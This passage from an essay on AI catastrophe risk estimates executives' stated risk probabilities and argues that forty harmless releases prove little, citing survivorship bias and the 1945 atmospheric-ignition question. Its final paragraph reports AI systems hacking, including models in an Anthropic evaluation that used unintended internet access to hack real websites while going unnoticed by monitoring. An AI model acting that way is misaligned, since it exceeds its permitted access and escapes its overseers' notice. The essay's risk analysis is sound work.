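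AI companies have too few decision-makers for this method, but an analyst could use a simpler version for one executive. Suppose the example company's chief executive said that one model added a 0.1% risk and withheld it, and said that another added a 0.05% risk and released it. The break-even probability was 0.4% both times. If she always understates her real belief by the same factor, that factor must be at least four to explain the first decision and at most eight to explain the second. If she says that a third model adds a 0.02% risk, the analyst can infer that she believes it adds between 0.08% and 0.16%.

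The factor reflects both the developer's exaggeration and the analyst's mistakes about her values. If she counts only half the loss the analyst assumed, the break-even probability is 0.8%, the factor is between eight and 16, and her belief about the third model is between 0.16% and 0.32%. Whether she counts half the loss or all of it, the analyst would correctly predict that she will release the model. The statements have to come from the person who decides, because pairing Hubinger's warnings with Amodei's decisions could produce a factor that describes neither of them.

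### What an absence of catastrophes shows

Forty releases without a catastrophe do little to show that the higher stated probabilities are wrong. If the risks were equal and independent, we can say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 7% per release, using the same calculation that put an upper limit on how often a company withholds models. Ruling out a risk of 0.4% per release in the same way would take about 750 harmless releases.

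The record barely distinguishes between smaller risks. At 0.4% per release, the chance of 40 harmless releases is 85%, and at 0.004% it is 99.8%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should give the lower one a probability of only 54% after those 40 releases.

Even the 7% bound holds only if the catastrophes would have happened by now. If the definition allows ten years for the harm to appear, the period for GPT-4 does not end until 2033. The bound also requires later models to be like earlier ones. Anthropic used the good behaviour of previous models as evidence about Mythos Preview, but gave it less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable.

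Extinction poses a further problem, because only survivors can examine the record. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which each of 40 releases carries a 5% risk of extinction, and another 1,000 in which the risk is 0.01%. About 129 worlds in the first group and 996 in the second survive, and the inhabitants of every surviving world see 40 harmless releases. Philosophers disagree about whether those inhabitants can treat their own survival as evidence that they live in a safer world. The problem does not arise for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because it would leave plenty of witnesses.

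A good outcome is also weak evidence that the decision was sensible. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they wrote in their report that further work on the question was highly desirable. The test went ahead. Häggström notes that we now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but those in charge did not know this at the time. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research.

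Near misses are more useful evidence because they are more common and people survive to count them. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI systems had also carried out hacks, and Anthropic then raised its grade for misalignment. But near misses can go unnoticed. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. If the example company's monitoring catches one near miss in ten, and five occur, there is a 59% chance that it misses them all.
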